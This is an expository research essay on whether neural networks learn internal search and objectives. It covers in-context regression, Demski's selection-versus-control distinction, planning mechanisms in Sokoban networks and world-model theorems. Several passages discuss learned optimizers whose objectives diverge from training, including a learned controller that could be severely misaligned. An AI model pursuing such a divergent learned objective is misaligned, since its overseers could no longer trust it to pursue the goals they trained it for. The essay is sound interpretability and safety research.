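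Their construction is short enough to give in full for a function with one output. Suppose the input contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its output $y_i$. A linear model with coefficients $w$ predicts $w\cdot x_i$, and half its average squared error is

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2.$$

Gradient descent changes $w$ in the direction that reduces this error fastest. If $w$ starts at zero and the step size is $\eta$, one step gives

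$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i,$$

so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$w_1\cdot x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

A layer of *linear attention* can compute this sum. An attention layer measures how well the current position matches each of the others, then adds up information from them in proportion to the match. In linear attention, the match is a product such as $x_i\cdot x$. An ordinary transformer first uses a function called softmax to convert the matches into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the linear layer's weights make it match inputs and add up the corresponding outputs, its result is the prediction above. If $w$ starts at some other value $w_0$, the layer adds up the errors $w_0\cdot x_i-y_i$ instead of the outputs.

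For example, suppose the function doubles its input and the examples are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. With $\eta=0.4$, the prediction for an input of 3 is $0.2\times(2\times3+4\times6)=6$, which is correct. If both examples had been $(1,2)$, the same step size would have given only 2.4. One step usually isn't enough to fit the examples, so training has to find a step size that works well on average.

### Evidence from trained networks

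The construction shows that a transformer could work this way, but training might not produce one that does. To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on functions with 10 inputs. They gave it 10 examples of each function and never repeated a function. Its predictions on 10,000 test functions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent with the best step size they could find.

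Two different algorithms can make the same predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets gave a network with the same error. On inputs larger than those in training, both methods got worse by about the same amount, because the step size no longer suited the data.

This is unusually good evidence about how a network works internally, but the network is very limited. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for such a layer and suitable random data, the weights with the lowest training error perform one step of gradient descent, so training could hardly have found anything else that performed as well.

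Networks with more layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a modified version, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for some directions affecting the error much more than others. In a five-layer network, they had to tune 10 extra numbers to get a close match, and their simple method of averaging the weights no longer preserved performance.

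They also dropped the requirement that each position contain both an input and its output. When inputs and outputs were in alternating positions, a two-layer network used its first layer to copy each pair into one position and its second to perform one step. The copying required softmax in the first layer.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the claim to networks that predict the next element of a sequence, the same kind of training that language models receive. Artificial systems generated the sequences, in the simplest case by applying a fixed linear rule to get from each element to the next. The hypothesis was that the network fits its own linear rule $\Phi$ by reducing

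$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\frac12\left\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\right\|^2,$$

the total squared error in predicting each element $s_{t'+1}$ from the one before it. This would be a learned objective in a fairly literal sense.

Several findings fit the hypothesis. Standard transformers with three and seven layers had nearly the same error as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy rather than for resemblance to the transformers. The networks also did not seem to rely on induction heads, whose accuracy falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows, while a fitted linear rule's does not. When the researchers replaced a later softmax layer with a linear one trained to imitate it, performance hardly changed as long as the inputs had enough dimensions.

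The evidence gets less direct as the networks get deeper. For deep linear networks, the researchers found a formula that reproduced the networks' behavior with 16 numbers per attention head instead of the original 3,200. But they had trouble relating the formula to their algorithm, so they used *probes*, simple readouts that try to recover a quantity from a layer's activity. Probes recovered the next element more accurately from later layers, as expected if the networks optimize gradually. However, many prediction methods would improve from layer to layer, and a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use.

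### A rival account with Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that gradient descent is too slow to describe how transformers do this task. They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 design on linear functions and added a separate readout to each layer, so they could treat the layers as successive steps of an algorithm. Some individual layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent.

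A better match was *Iterative Newton's Method*. Fitting a linear function exactly requires a kind of division by a matrix $S$ that summarizes the inputs, and the method finds the inverse of $S$ by repeatedly improving an estimate $M$:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k.$$

The rule also works with ordinary numbers. Starting from a guess of 0.1 for the inverse of 4, it gives 0.16, then 0.2176, then about 0.246, then about 0.2499. Each step squares the relative error, so accuracy improves quickly. Each of the transformer's middle layers made about as much progress as three steps of this method.

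Fu and colleagues also used inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent is much slower on such data because the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the imbalance, while for Newton's method the number grows only with the logarithm of the imbalance. The transformer performed well on these inputs, as Newton's method does.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem. The deep networks of von Oswald and colleagues also outperformed plain gradient descent by correcting for this imbalance, and Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method. But similar rates of improvement aren't enough to identify an algorithm. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers with suitable weights can also approximate second-order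 methods for logistic regression, which predicts categories instead of quantities. It leaves open whether training would find those weights.

The dispute makes these networks awkward examples of search. Hubinger and colleagues give gradient descent as an example of an optimizer, but Newton's method, as used here, is closer to direct calculation, which Vendrov would not count as search. It would be strange if a network's safety depended on which of these two methods it used to fit a line.

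### Large language models

Evidence for either method in large language models is much weaker. Fu and colleagues describe a disagreement between two research groups. Dai and colleagues concluded from tests on language tasks that models given examples in a prompt behave much like models trained on those examples by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues argued that real language models don't use gradient descent to learn from a prompt.

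Changing the order of the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer. A gradient descent step on the whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, because it adds up the same terms. This is a reason to doubt the simplest version of the claim, that the model performs such a step on the examples in its prompt. It doesn't count against every version, since a method that processed the examples one at a time could depend on their order.

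*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that the constructions assume linear regression and inputs in a special format. It also describes a general way to rewrite the output of linear attention as the prediction of a linear model after gradient descent. If this rewriting is always possible, the fact that a layer can be described as gradient descent is weak evidence that it is doing anything unusual. The stronger evidence is that training produced the particular weights that fit the examples in the prompt.

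A language model may also be recognizing a task it already knows. If a prompt shows three English words with their French translations, the model only has to work out that the task is translation, not learn French from the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their 2022 findings to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from context.

### Does fitting examples create a dangerous objective?

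MIT CSAIL's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* describes related research on linear models inside transformers, saying that the model "simulates and trains a smaller version of itself". This makes the process sound more like an agent than it is. In the one-layer construction, the network can add up the outputs $y_i$, weighted by how well their inputs match the new one, without computing $w$. Von Oswald and colleagues note that such a layer is equivalent to *kernel smoothing*, a standard way of averaging nearby data points. They consider that description too limited for deeper networks, which can adjust their predictions repeatedly.

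If a deep network does reduce $L(w)$ step by step, its options are settings of a small predictor, and its objective is to fit the examples in the current input. That objective doesn't rank actions by their effects on the world or favor inputs that are easier to predict, and the fitting starts again with each new input. In the green arrow example, however, the network picks its moves according to where they lead, so if its objective is wrong, it uses its skill to reach the wrong destination.

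A network can keep using a learned fitting objective on a task it doesn't suit. In a small-scale, harmless case, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on sequences, then gave them ordinary regression problems, with inputs and outputs in alternating positions. The networks improved as they saw more examples, but did worse than they could have. They had learned to predict each element from the one before, so they also predicted each new input from the previous, unrelated output. With $n$ examples, this adds $n-1$ meaningless pairs to the fit.

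An agent that learns from context is a more serious case. If a network tries actions, observes the rewards and changes its behavior in response, what it learns affects what it does to its surroundings. The same fitting procedure could also supply the predictions for a planner. Learning from context can therefore be harmful, but a network needs something more, such as choosing actions for their expected results, to have the worrying kind of objective described in the 2019 paper.

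### Selection and control

The argument over these networks is partly about what "optimizer" should mean. Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the work on learned optimizers, proposes splitting the concept in two. A *selection* process can try out any of its options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and only has to output a good one at the end. A *control* process gets one attempt, like a heat-seeking missile that uses its sensors to correct its course but can't fly several paths and keep the best.

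Demski arranges examples by how agent-like they are. A bottle cap doesn't sense or respond to its surroundings. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, with many responses and no obvious place where it stores a target. A guided missile may use a simple model of its target's position, but can probably calculate its course from formulas. A chess program also has to control the course of a real game, and it does so through internal selection, evaluating many moves before it plays one.

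Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes the chess program and leaves out the others. Demski thought this choice wasn't obviously right, because systems seem to become agent-like before they start to search. In trained networks, the distinction is between *learned search*, where the network selects among options internally, and *learned control*, where it steers toward some result through its responses alone. Demski suggested that a learned controller could be severely misaligned, but would not carry out a betrayal that it had explicitly planned.

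In-context regression doesn't fit neatly into either of the two. Gradient descent has the form of selection, since it tries one setting of $w$ after another and only the last one matters. But a seven-layer network that takes one step per layer tries only about seven settings. Demski observes that a good search algorithm contains something like a controller, which decides what to try next, and better decisions mean fewer trials. In the extreme case, von Oswald and colleagues designed a special attention layer that solves the fitting problem in one step, with a completely explicit objective but without comparing any alternatives.

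Demski's readers also disagreed about where to draw the line. One preferred to distinguish internal search from reliably pushing the world toward some outcome, and thought the first implied the second. Another replied that a system searches within its own model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the search may not optimize anything outside the model. Demski admitted to still being somewhat confused about the distinction. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, later recommended a different introduction to the subject, partly because it "deemphasises the mechanism of optimisation".

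A definition that ignores mechanism has its own problem because it lets anyone attribute an objective to anything. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system appears to pursue its *behavioral objective*, and remark that even a brick arguably has one. They therefore distinguish the behavioral objective from the learned objective.

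Whether narrow training can prevent learned optimizers depends partly on how "optimizer" is defined. A network that learns a fixed procedure or a set of responses instead of search is not an optimizer under the narrow definition, but it might be under a broad one that includes control. The budget and compression arguments concern search, so they give little reason to think that narrow training would prevent learned control.

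### How to recognize search

Evidence that a network searches should show three things. First, the network represents alternatives, including some that it doesn't choose. Second, it evaluates them, using an internal quantity that reflects how good each one is. Third, changing that quantity changes which alternative the network picks.

A researcher studying a network that solves mazes might look for signs of two different routes in its activity at a junction. Finding them wouldn't show that the network compares the routes, because it could be representing the layout of the passages without treating them as choices. The researcher would then look for a quantity that tracks the length of each route, and alter it to make the longer route appear shorter. If the network switched to the longer route, a comparison of lengths would probably be guiding its choice. Gibson and colleagues ran a similar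 causal experiment when they moved a task vector from one sequence to another, although the vector identified a Markov chain rather than the value of an option.

The table applies these requirements to the cases above. The entries are judgments, and some of them depend on how strictly one reads "alternatives".

| Method | Represents alternatives? | Evaluates them? | Does the evaluation determine the output? |
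|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-following | No | No | No |
| Arithmetic heuristics | Only as possible answers | Adds up votes for each answer | Yes |
| Clock arithmetic | Only as possible answers | Scores each by its match to a calculated sum | Yes |
| Induction head | Only as possible next states | Counts past occurrences | Yes |
| One-layer regression | No | No | No |
| Deep regression, if it uses gradient descent | One predictor at a time | Measures its errors on the examples | Yes |
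| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Estimates where each move leads | Yes |

Three methods that don't search still have scores that determine the output, as does any network that chooses from a list of answers, such as an image classifier. For a network to count as an optimizer, its evaluation therefore has to be more than a final readout. The chess program works out the consequences of each candidate move before determining which is best, whereas the clock network's calculation has already fixed the answer by the time the scores appear.

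Changing the goal can help separate these cases. If a researcher can edit the part of a maze network that represents the exit, and the network then takes the best route to the new location, some general procedure must be using that representation. That procedure could still be a fixed one that takes a destination as input, so the test works best alongside evidence that the network evaluated and rejected other routes.

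A failure to find search is harder to interpret, because the network may represent its options in a form that researchers don't recognize. Researchers could test the same methods on a network that is known to search. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search over predicted future states into the network. If a method failed to detect the search in TreeQN, it could not support a claim that another network doesn't search.

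## Has internal search appeared in networks trained on one narrow task?

Much of this kind of evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which makes it very unlikely that any fast method solves every level. If the 2019 arguments are right, a game like this should favor search.

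In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban without giving them a search program or a description of the rules. The levels were 10-by-10 grids with four boxes. A network received a picture of the grid and chose a direction to move. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target, and it lost a fraction of a point with every step.

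Their main design, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The layers apply the same weights at every square of the grid and keep information from one move to the next. After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. ATreeC, a network with a tree search built into its design, solved 57%.

### Many levels and few levels

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and a smaller network, DRC(1,1), on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. The smaller network has a single layer and runs it once per move. After training on 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. For the smaller network, the gap was 33.5 points. In tests with seven boxes instead of four, the larger network's performance fell by 3.5% and the smaller network's by 18.5%.

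The two networks differ much more in computation than in storage. The larger one has about 2.0 million weights and the smaller one 1.75 million, but the larger one does about three times as much computation. In the budget model, a network that can do more computation at run time has more to gain from search. That would fit the larger network's smaller gap, which may seem surprising because larger networks can usually memorize more. The experiment varied size and computation together, though, so it can't show which of them mattered.

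Networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on their own training levels, although a short list of levels should be easier to memorize. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration. A network that learns from rewards can memorize a solution only after finding one, and a large set of levels includes enough easy ones to prepare it for the hard ones. They also trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, which removes the need to explore. Both then fitted small training sets about equally well, but the larger network still did better on new levels.

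In another test, the researchers made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory isn't laid out as a grid, did not improve. A stored response to the opening position wouldn't improve with time, so the DRC networks were evidently still computing during the extra steps. But this evidence is only behavioral, and heuristics that refine an answer in stages could also benefit from a delay.

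### A plan that researchers can read and edit

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) network. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained a probe on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Across the grid, the probe's predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

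The routes changed as the network ran. In one level, the first plan was to push a box into a corridor that the player needed to pass through. After a few more rounds of computation, the plan had changed to a longer route that left the level solvable.

The researchers also designed 200 levels around this kind of mistake. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box is at the far end. The obvious move, pushing the first box straight onto its target, shuts the player out of the corridor. The network solved none of these levels by default, but it solved most of them when given extra time to compute before moving. Editing the plan inside the network could also make it solve levels it otherwise failed, without the extra time.

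To test whether the plans affected behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels where one box could take a short or a long route to its target. They then edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the box as starting along the long one. The network took the long route in 56% to 81% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. With random edits of a similar size, it did so in 4% to 32% of attempts.

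### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of another DRC(3,3) network. The network's working memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the *path channels*, the numbers represent future movements. For instance, in a channel for pushing boxes right, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right.

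Short pieces of path first appear next to boxes and targets. The network then extends them one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. A simplified equation shows the main steps. It is an illustration, and the real network has several nonlinear operations that it leaves out. Let $r_n(x)$ be the strength, after $n$ rounds, of the plan to push a box right from square $x$, where $x$ counts squares from left to right. Then roughly

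$$r_{n+1}(x)=f\,r_n(x-1)+b\,r_n(x+1)+s(x)-k\,d_n(x).$$

- The first term extends a path forward. A push to the right from $x-1$ moves the box to $x$, where the player can push it right again.
- The second term extends a path backward. If the plan includes a push to the right from $x+1$, the box has to get there somehow, and a push from $x$ would do it.
- The third term, $s(x)$, depends on what is on the grid. It is positive near boxes and targets, where paths start, and negative at walls.
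- The last term makes plans compete. Here $d_n(x)$ is the strength of a plan to push the same box down instead, and a strong plan in one direction suppresses the other.

Other connections let a path turn. They are weaker than the ones that extend it straight ahead, so paths tend to turn only when something blocks them.

The first two terms also remove bad paths, because they carry negative numbers as well as positive ones. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued upward, then turned and hit a wall. The negative number at the wall spread back along the path and weakened it at the junction, which let a path in the other direction grow and reach the box. When the researchers changed the numbers near the wall from negative to positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

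They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels in which a planned step had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative number positive prevented the weakening 85% of the time in channels that store moves far in the future. In channels for the next ten or so moves, it worked only 49% of the time. The researchers suggest that negative numbers in those channels have other uses, such as suppressing competing plans.

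The competition was easiest to see in a level with two equally good routes. At first the network represented both, one slightly more strongly, and within two steps the stronger representation had suppressed the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

To measure how much the network relies on its stored plan, the researchers erased the previous contents of the path channels at every step, so the network had to recompute them from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of this difference is because there are more path channels, but erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

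Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, similar extension weights and competition in four more networks trained from different random starting points. This makes it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run. However, all five networks had the same design, which suits this method well. The layers apply the same weights at every square and in every round, so a network has to learn only once how to extend a path. The networks also reuse their weights in a loop, which Vendrov thought would make a network more likely to learn search.

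Reusing weights may help without being essential. Guez and colleagues found that a network without loops solved 96% of the test levels, though it had about 25 times as many weights as DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a network of this type.

### Walking in circles to gain time

A path can grow only a few squares before each move, so a long route may not be ready when the level starts. This helps explain why thinking time improves performance. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a DRC(3,3) network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. The slow growth of paths may also explain this habit.

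Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers made the network stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also trained networks that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller this penalty was, the more the networks stood still instead of circling. The total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed about the same, which suggests that most of the circling was a way to gain time for computation.

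### Does the network search?

A network that searches should represent alternatives, evaluate them, and choose according to the evaluation. DRC(3,3) represents competing routes, including some that it abandons. The strength of a route reflects whether it connects a box to a target and whether it runs into a wall, and changing these strengths changes which route the network plans. This comparison happens before the answer is fixed, unlike the final scoring in the clock-arithmetic network. By these criteria, DRC(3,3) searches, at least when it chooses a route for a single box.

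In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. They looked for an internal quantity that gives the value of each plan and didn't find one. They also found that thinking time didn't help most on levels where A*, the standard route-finding algorithm, has to examine many positions. The later discovery that paths compete within the path channels could reconcile the two papers. Each step of a path has its own strength, and paths compete square by square, so the network may never compute a single value for a whole plan.

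Hubinger and colleagues also require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. It is harder to say whether this network does. Training subtracted 0.1 points per step, which favors short solutions. To see whether the path channels measure length, the 2025 team gave the network a head start on two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

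So the network favors whichever route is complete and strong first, usually a short one because short routes take fewer rounds to build. This criterion differs from the base objective but agrees with it in most levels. The difference is harmless here, unlike the misdirected goals that worry safety researchers. The 2025 paper nevertheless concludes that the network is a learned optimizer that acts on its surroundings, and therefore that such systems exist.

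This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on a generous reading of "objective". Researchers have not yet found any part of the network that evaluates finished plans. The preference for completed routes comes from the way paths grow and suppress each other, so a skeptic could say that the paths merely compete and the network has no objective. The paper responds that the strengths work much like a value function, which estimates how good each action would be in each position. Positive values start at targets, negative ones start at obstacles, and both spread to the moves that lead there. That seems close enough to an objective to matter for safety, because a network that attached the positive values to the wrong objects would presumably plan routes to those objects.

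The search is also limited in scope. The researchers can explain how the network finds a route for a box, but not what makes it switch to another box. Moving the player one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changed the plan for no apparent reason. The network probably combines search over routes with heuristics for everything else, much as Hubinger suggested people do.

### Looking ahead in chess

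The evidence from chess is less complete. According to Bush and colleagues, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, but didn't investigate whether the network can plan more generally. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) describe such findings as look-ahead of a few steps, and say that this research explains particular mechanisms and not the whole algorithm.

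A network can look ahead without searching. It might represent the move it will make two turns from now because the position resembles others where the same sequence of moves worked, without comparing that sequence to any other. To show search in chess networks, researchers would need evidence like that from Sokoban networks, where two candidate plans are active at once and one suppresses the other. Still, a chess network that represents future moves does more than match the current position to a stored reply. This somewhat supports the 2019 conjecture that a network trained to play chess well would learn something like search.

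### Where search fails or isn't needed

The Sokoban network's search breaks down in larger levels. To test it on grids of other sizes, the 2024 team replaced the network's fixed-size output with a simple readout, then tried zig-zag levels, which are long but straightforward. The network solved them on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on all larger ones, no matter how much computing time it had.

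The 2025 paper traces failures like this to signals that fade as a path gets longer. Training produced a general method of finding routes, but it never required paths of that length, so it made the extension weights only strong enough for 10-by-10 grids. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25, though stronger boosts could trap the plan in a loop from which it couldn't backtrack.

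External search still solved more of the hardest levels. Guez and colleagues' best network on these levels, which had nine layers, solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes. A tree search program guided by a small network solved 94% but took 10 hours.

Other networks had more trouble with path-finding. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) cite an argument by Knutson and colleagues that networks that solve mazes by repeating the same computation don't generalize well and fail to implement correct algorithms. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that small transformers rarely learned to search large graphs. So a network trained on one kind of task that rewards search may not learn to search, even when the task has a huge number of instances.

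Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, describe a related problem with Searchformer, a language model that other researchers trained to imitate the steps of the A* search algorithm. Searchformer had to keep the whole search history in its input, and it performed worse as problems became more complex. Futuhi and Sturtevant avoided this by giving small models an external memory and showing them only the part they needed at each step. These models learned to search mazes depth-first, following one passage to its end before trying another. The result shows that a transformer can follow a search procedure in small steps, but it doesn't show that training would discover one, because the programmers had supplied the procedure.

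Some puzzles that seem to require planning can be solved without search. In the pancake puzzle, which Futuhi and Sturtevant also used, the only move is to flip some number of pancakes at the top of a stack, and the goal is to sort them with the largest at the bottom. Twenty pancakes can be stacked in more than $10^{18}$ orders, but a fixed procedure can sort any of them. It repeatedly finds the largest pancake that is out of place, brings it to the top with one flip, and moves it into position with a second. If the sizes from top to bottom are 3, 1, 4, 2, the stack becomes 4, 1, 3, 2 and then 2, 3, 1, 4. Two more flips sort it.

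A small model that learned this procedure from examples succeeded more than 99% of the time on stacks it hadn't seen. The procedure never compares alternatives, though it may use more flips than necessary. This limits the budget argument, because a vast number of instances with different solutions favors search only if no short procedure can produce those solutions directly. Sokoban probably has no such procedure that works for every level, but many of the jobs developers would give to AI services might have one.

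### How narrow was the training?

Sokoban is a single task with stable rules, and every training level had the same size and number of boxes. By these measures, the network's training was at least as narrow as that of most proposed AI services, yet it learned to search. This is strong evidence that limiting a system to one job doesn't by itself prevent learned optimizers.

The training was still broad in the number and variety of levels. The networks that researchers decoded had all trained on the set of 900,000 levels, which require many different routes. The budget argument correctly predicts search in this case. The compression argument does too, because a few rules for extending paths take far fewer weights than 900,000 separate solutions. The results therefore don't rule out that training on a small, fixed set of cases would prevent search.

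Guez and colleagues varied the number of levels but didn't examine the networks' internal workings, and the later studies did so only for networks trained on the full set, so none of these experiments shows whether a network trained on 1,000 levels has path channels. With 10,000 levels, the larger network's small gap suggests that it had learned a general method, plausibly the same planning mechanism. With 1,000 levels, its behavior is weaker evidence, because poor exploration could hide whatever method it was learning.

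Even 1,000 levels might not count as few instances. In a level with 40 open squares, four boxes can be arranged in 91,390 ways, and the player can stand on any of the 36 remaining squares. This gives about 3.3 million positions, although many cannot be reached from the starting position. A network that learns by trial and error encounters many positions and has to make a decision in each, so a complicated level is much like the single long maze.

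The 2025 team checked saved copies of their network and found that competition between directions had formed after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. That is about 160,000 attempts at levels if each attempt lasts 120 steps, the limit that Guez and colleagues used. The network may therefore have developed this part of its planning mechanism before it had seen most of the 900,000 levels.

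A network trained on fewer levels might develop the same mechanism just as early. If so, it could later switch to memorizing, as some of Gibson and colleagues' networks did. Researchers could test this by training networks on 1,000 and 10,000 levels and looking for path channels at several stages of training.

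## Does serving many goals force a system to model its environment?

Experiments on Sokoban networks show what those networks learned, not what every capable system has to learn. But some theorems establish that a system able to achieve enough different goals must contain a *world model*, which is information about how its environment responds to actions. This is the closest anyone has come to proving that a variety of goals selects for a particular internal structure. A system that compares plans by their results needs some way to predict those results, though a world model isn't itself search.

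People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among its meanings, and adds that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more strictly, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the *transition probabilities* $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

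### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal, and chooses actions without randomness.

A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

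The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The theorem then says that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with

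$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\leq\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimate improves as the agent gets more reliable or can handle deeper goals. An agent with a $\delta$ of 0.9 needs goals about ten times as deep as a perfect agent does to give the same guarantee. The agent doesn't need to be good at every goal, because the proof uses only about $n$ goals for each transition.

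### A robot at a sticky door

The proof works by asking the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes and swings shut again afterward. A researcher doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the robot, but can give it goals of the following kind: *either turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times, or turn right, then push it ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.*

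The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier option. Its first turn reveals its choice.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left when $k$ reaches 7, and dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. This matches the door's true rate partly by luck, since any door that opens between about 65% and 74% of the time would produce the same switch. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, and at that depth the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.14. With 100 pushes, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to about 69.4% to 70.4%.

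A less reliable robot makes the switching point less certain. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot may first turn left at 6, 7 or 8. The method can also miss rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, then with 100 attempts and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the permitted error is more than three times that probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the method's estimates fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still fairly accurate on average. The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the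 method can extract an existing model, but is no evidence that agents built differently would have one.

### Looking one step ahead

However, Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is perfect at all goals it must achieve immediately after its first action reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. The best bound anyone can derive from its policy is an error of at most 1, which holds for any guess.

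To open the door in one step, a robot needs to know whether pushing works better than kicking, but not how often either works. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

An earlier paper by Richens and Everitt, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), varies the environment instead of the goal. It proves that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to these changes takes more knowledge than achieving many goals in one fixed environment. Suppose a machine's temperature and its warning light always change together. An agent that can predict how its actions affect both can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know that the heat turns on the light. But if someone disconnects the light, the agent needs to know which one causes the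 other.

### Good regulators

The idea that control requires a model goes back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated". A regulator here is anything that keeps an outcome predictable, as a thermostat does with temperature.

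Their proof establishes much less. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth explains that the proof counts a regulator as a model if its output depends only on the state of the system, with no added randomness. A device that just copies its input would qualify. Richens and colleagues point out that a device that takes the same action in every state would too. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects that such a permissive definition applies even to systems that don't use an internal model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend the related idea that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. But this interpretation doesn't tell us how the agent works.

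Wentworth repairs the theorem by making the system store information before it is told what the information is for. Suppose an inspection system examines a machine and can keep only a short summary of its readings. Later it receives the price of a replacement part and has to decide whether to buy the part. Buying is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is greater than the price divided by the damage a fault would cause.

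Suppose one set of readings implies a 20% chance of a fault and another implies 30%. If the part always costs half as much as the damage, the right decision is not to buy it in either case, so the summary doesn't need to distinguish them. If the part might cost a quarter as much, the summary does need to distinguish them, because at that price it is right to buy at 30% but not at 20%. If the part might cost any fraction of the damage, any two different probabilities lead to different decisions at some price, so the summary has to preserve the exact probability.

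In the general theorem, the later information selects which of many "games" the system will play. The games must be varied enough that any two different *posteriors* (the probabilities of all the system's possible states, given the data) call for different decisions in at least one game. If the summary stores as little as possible while still allowing perfect decisions, it must be equivalent to the posterior.

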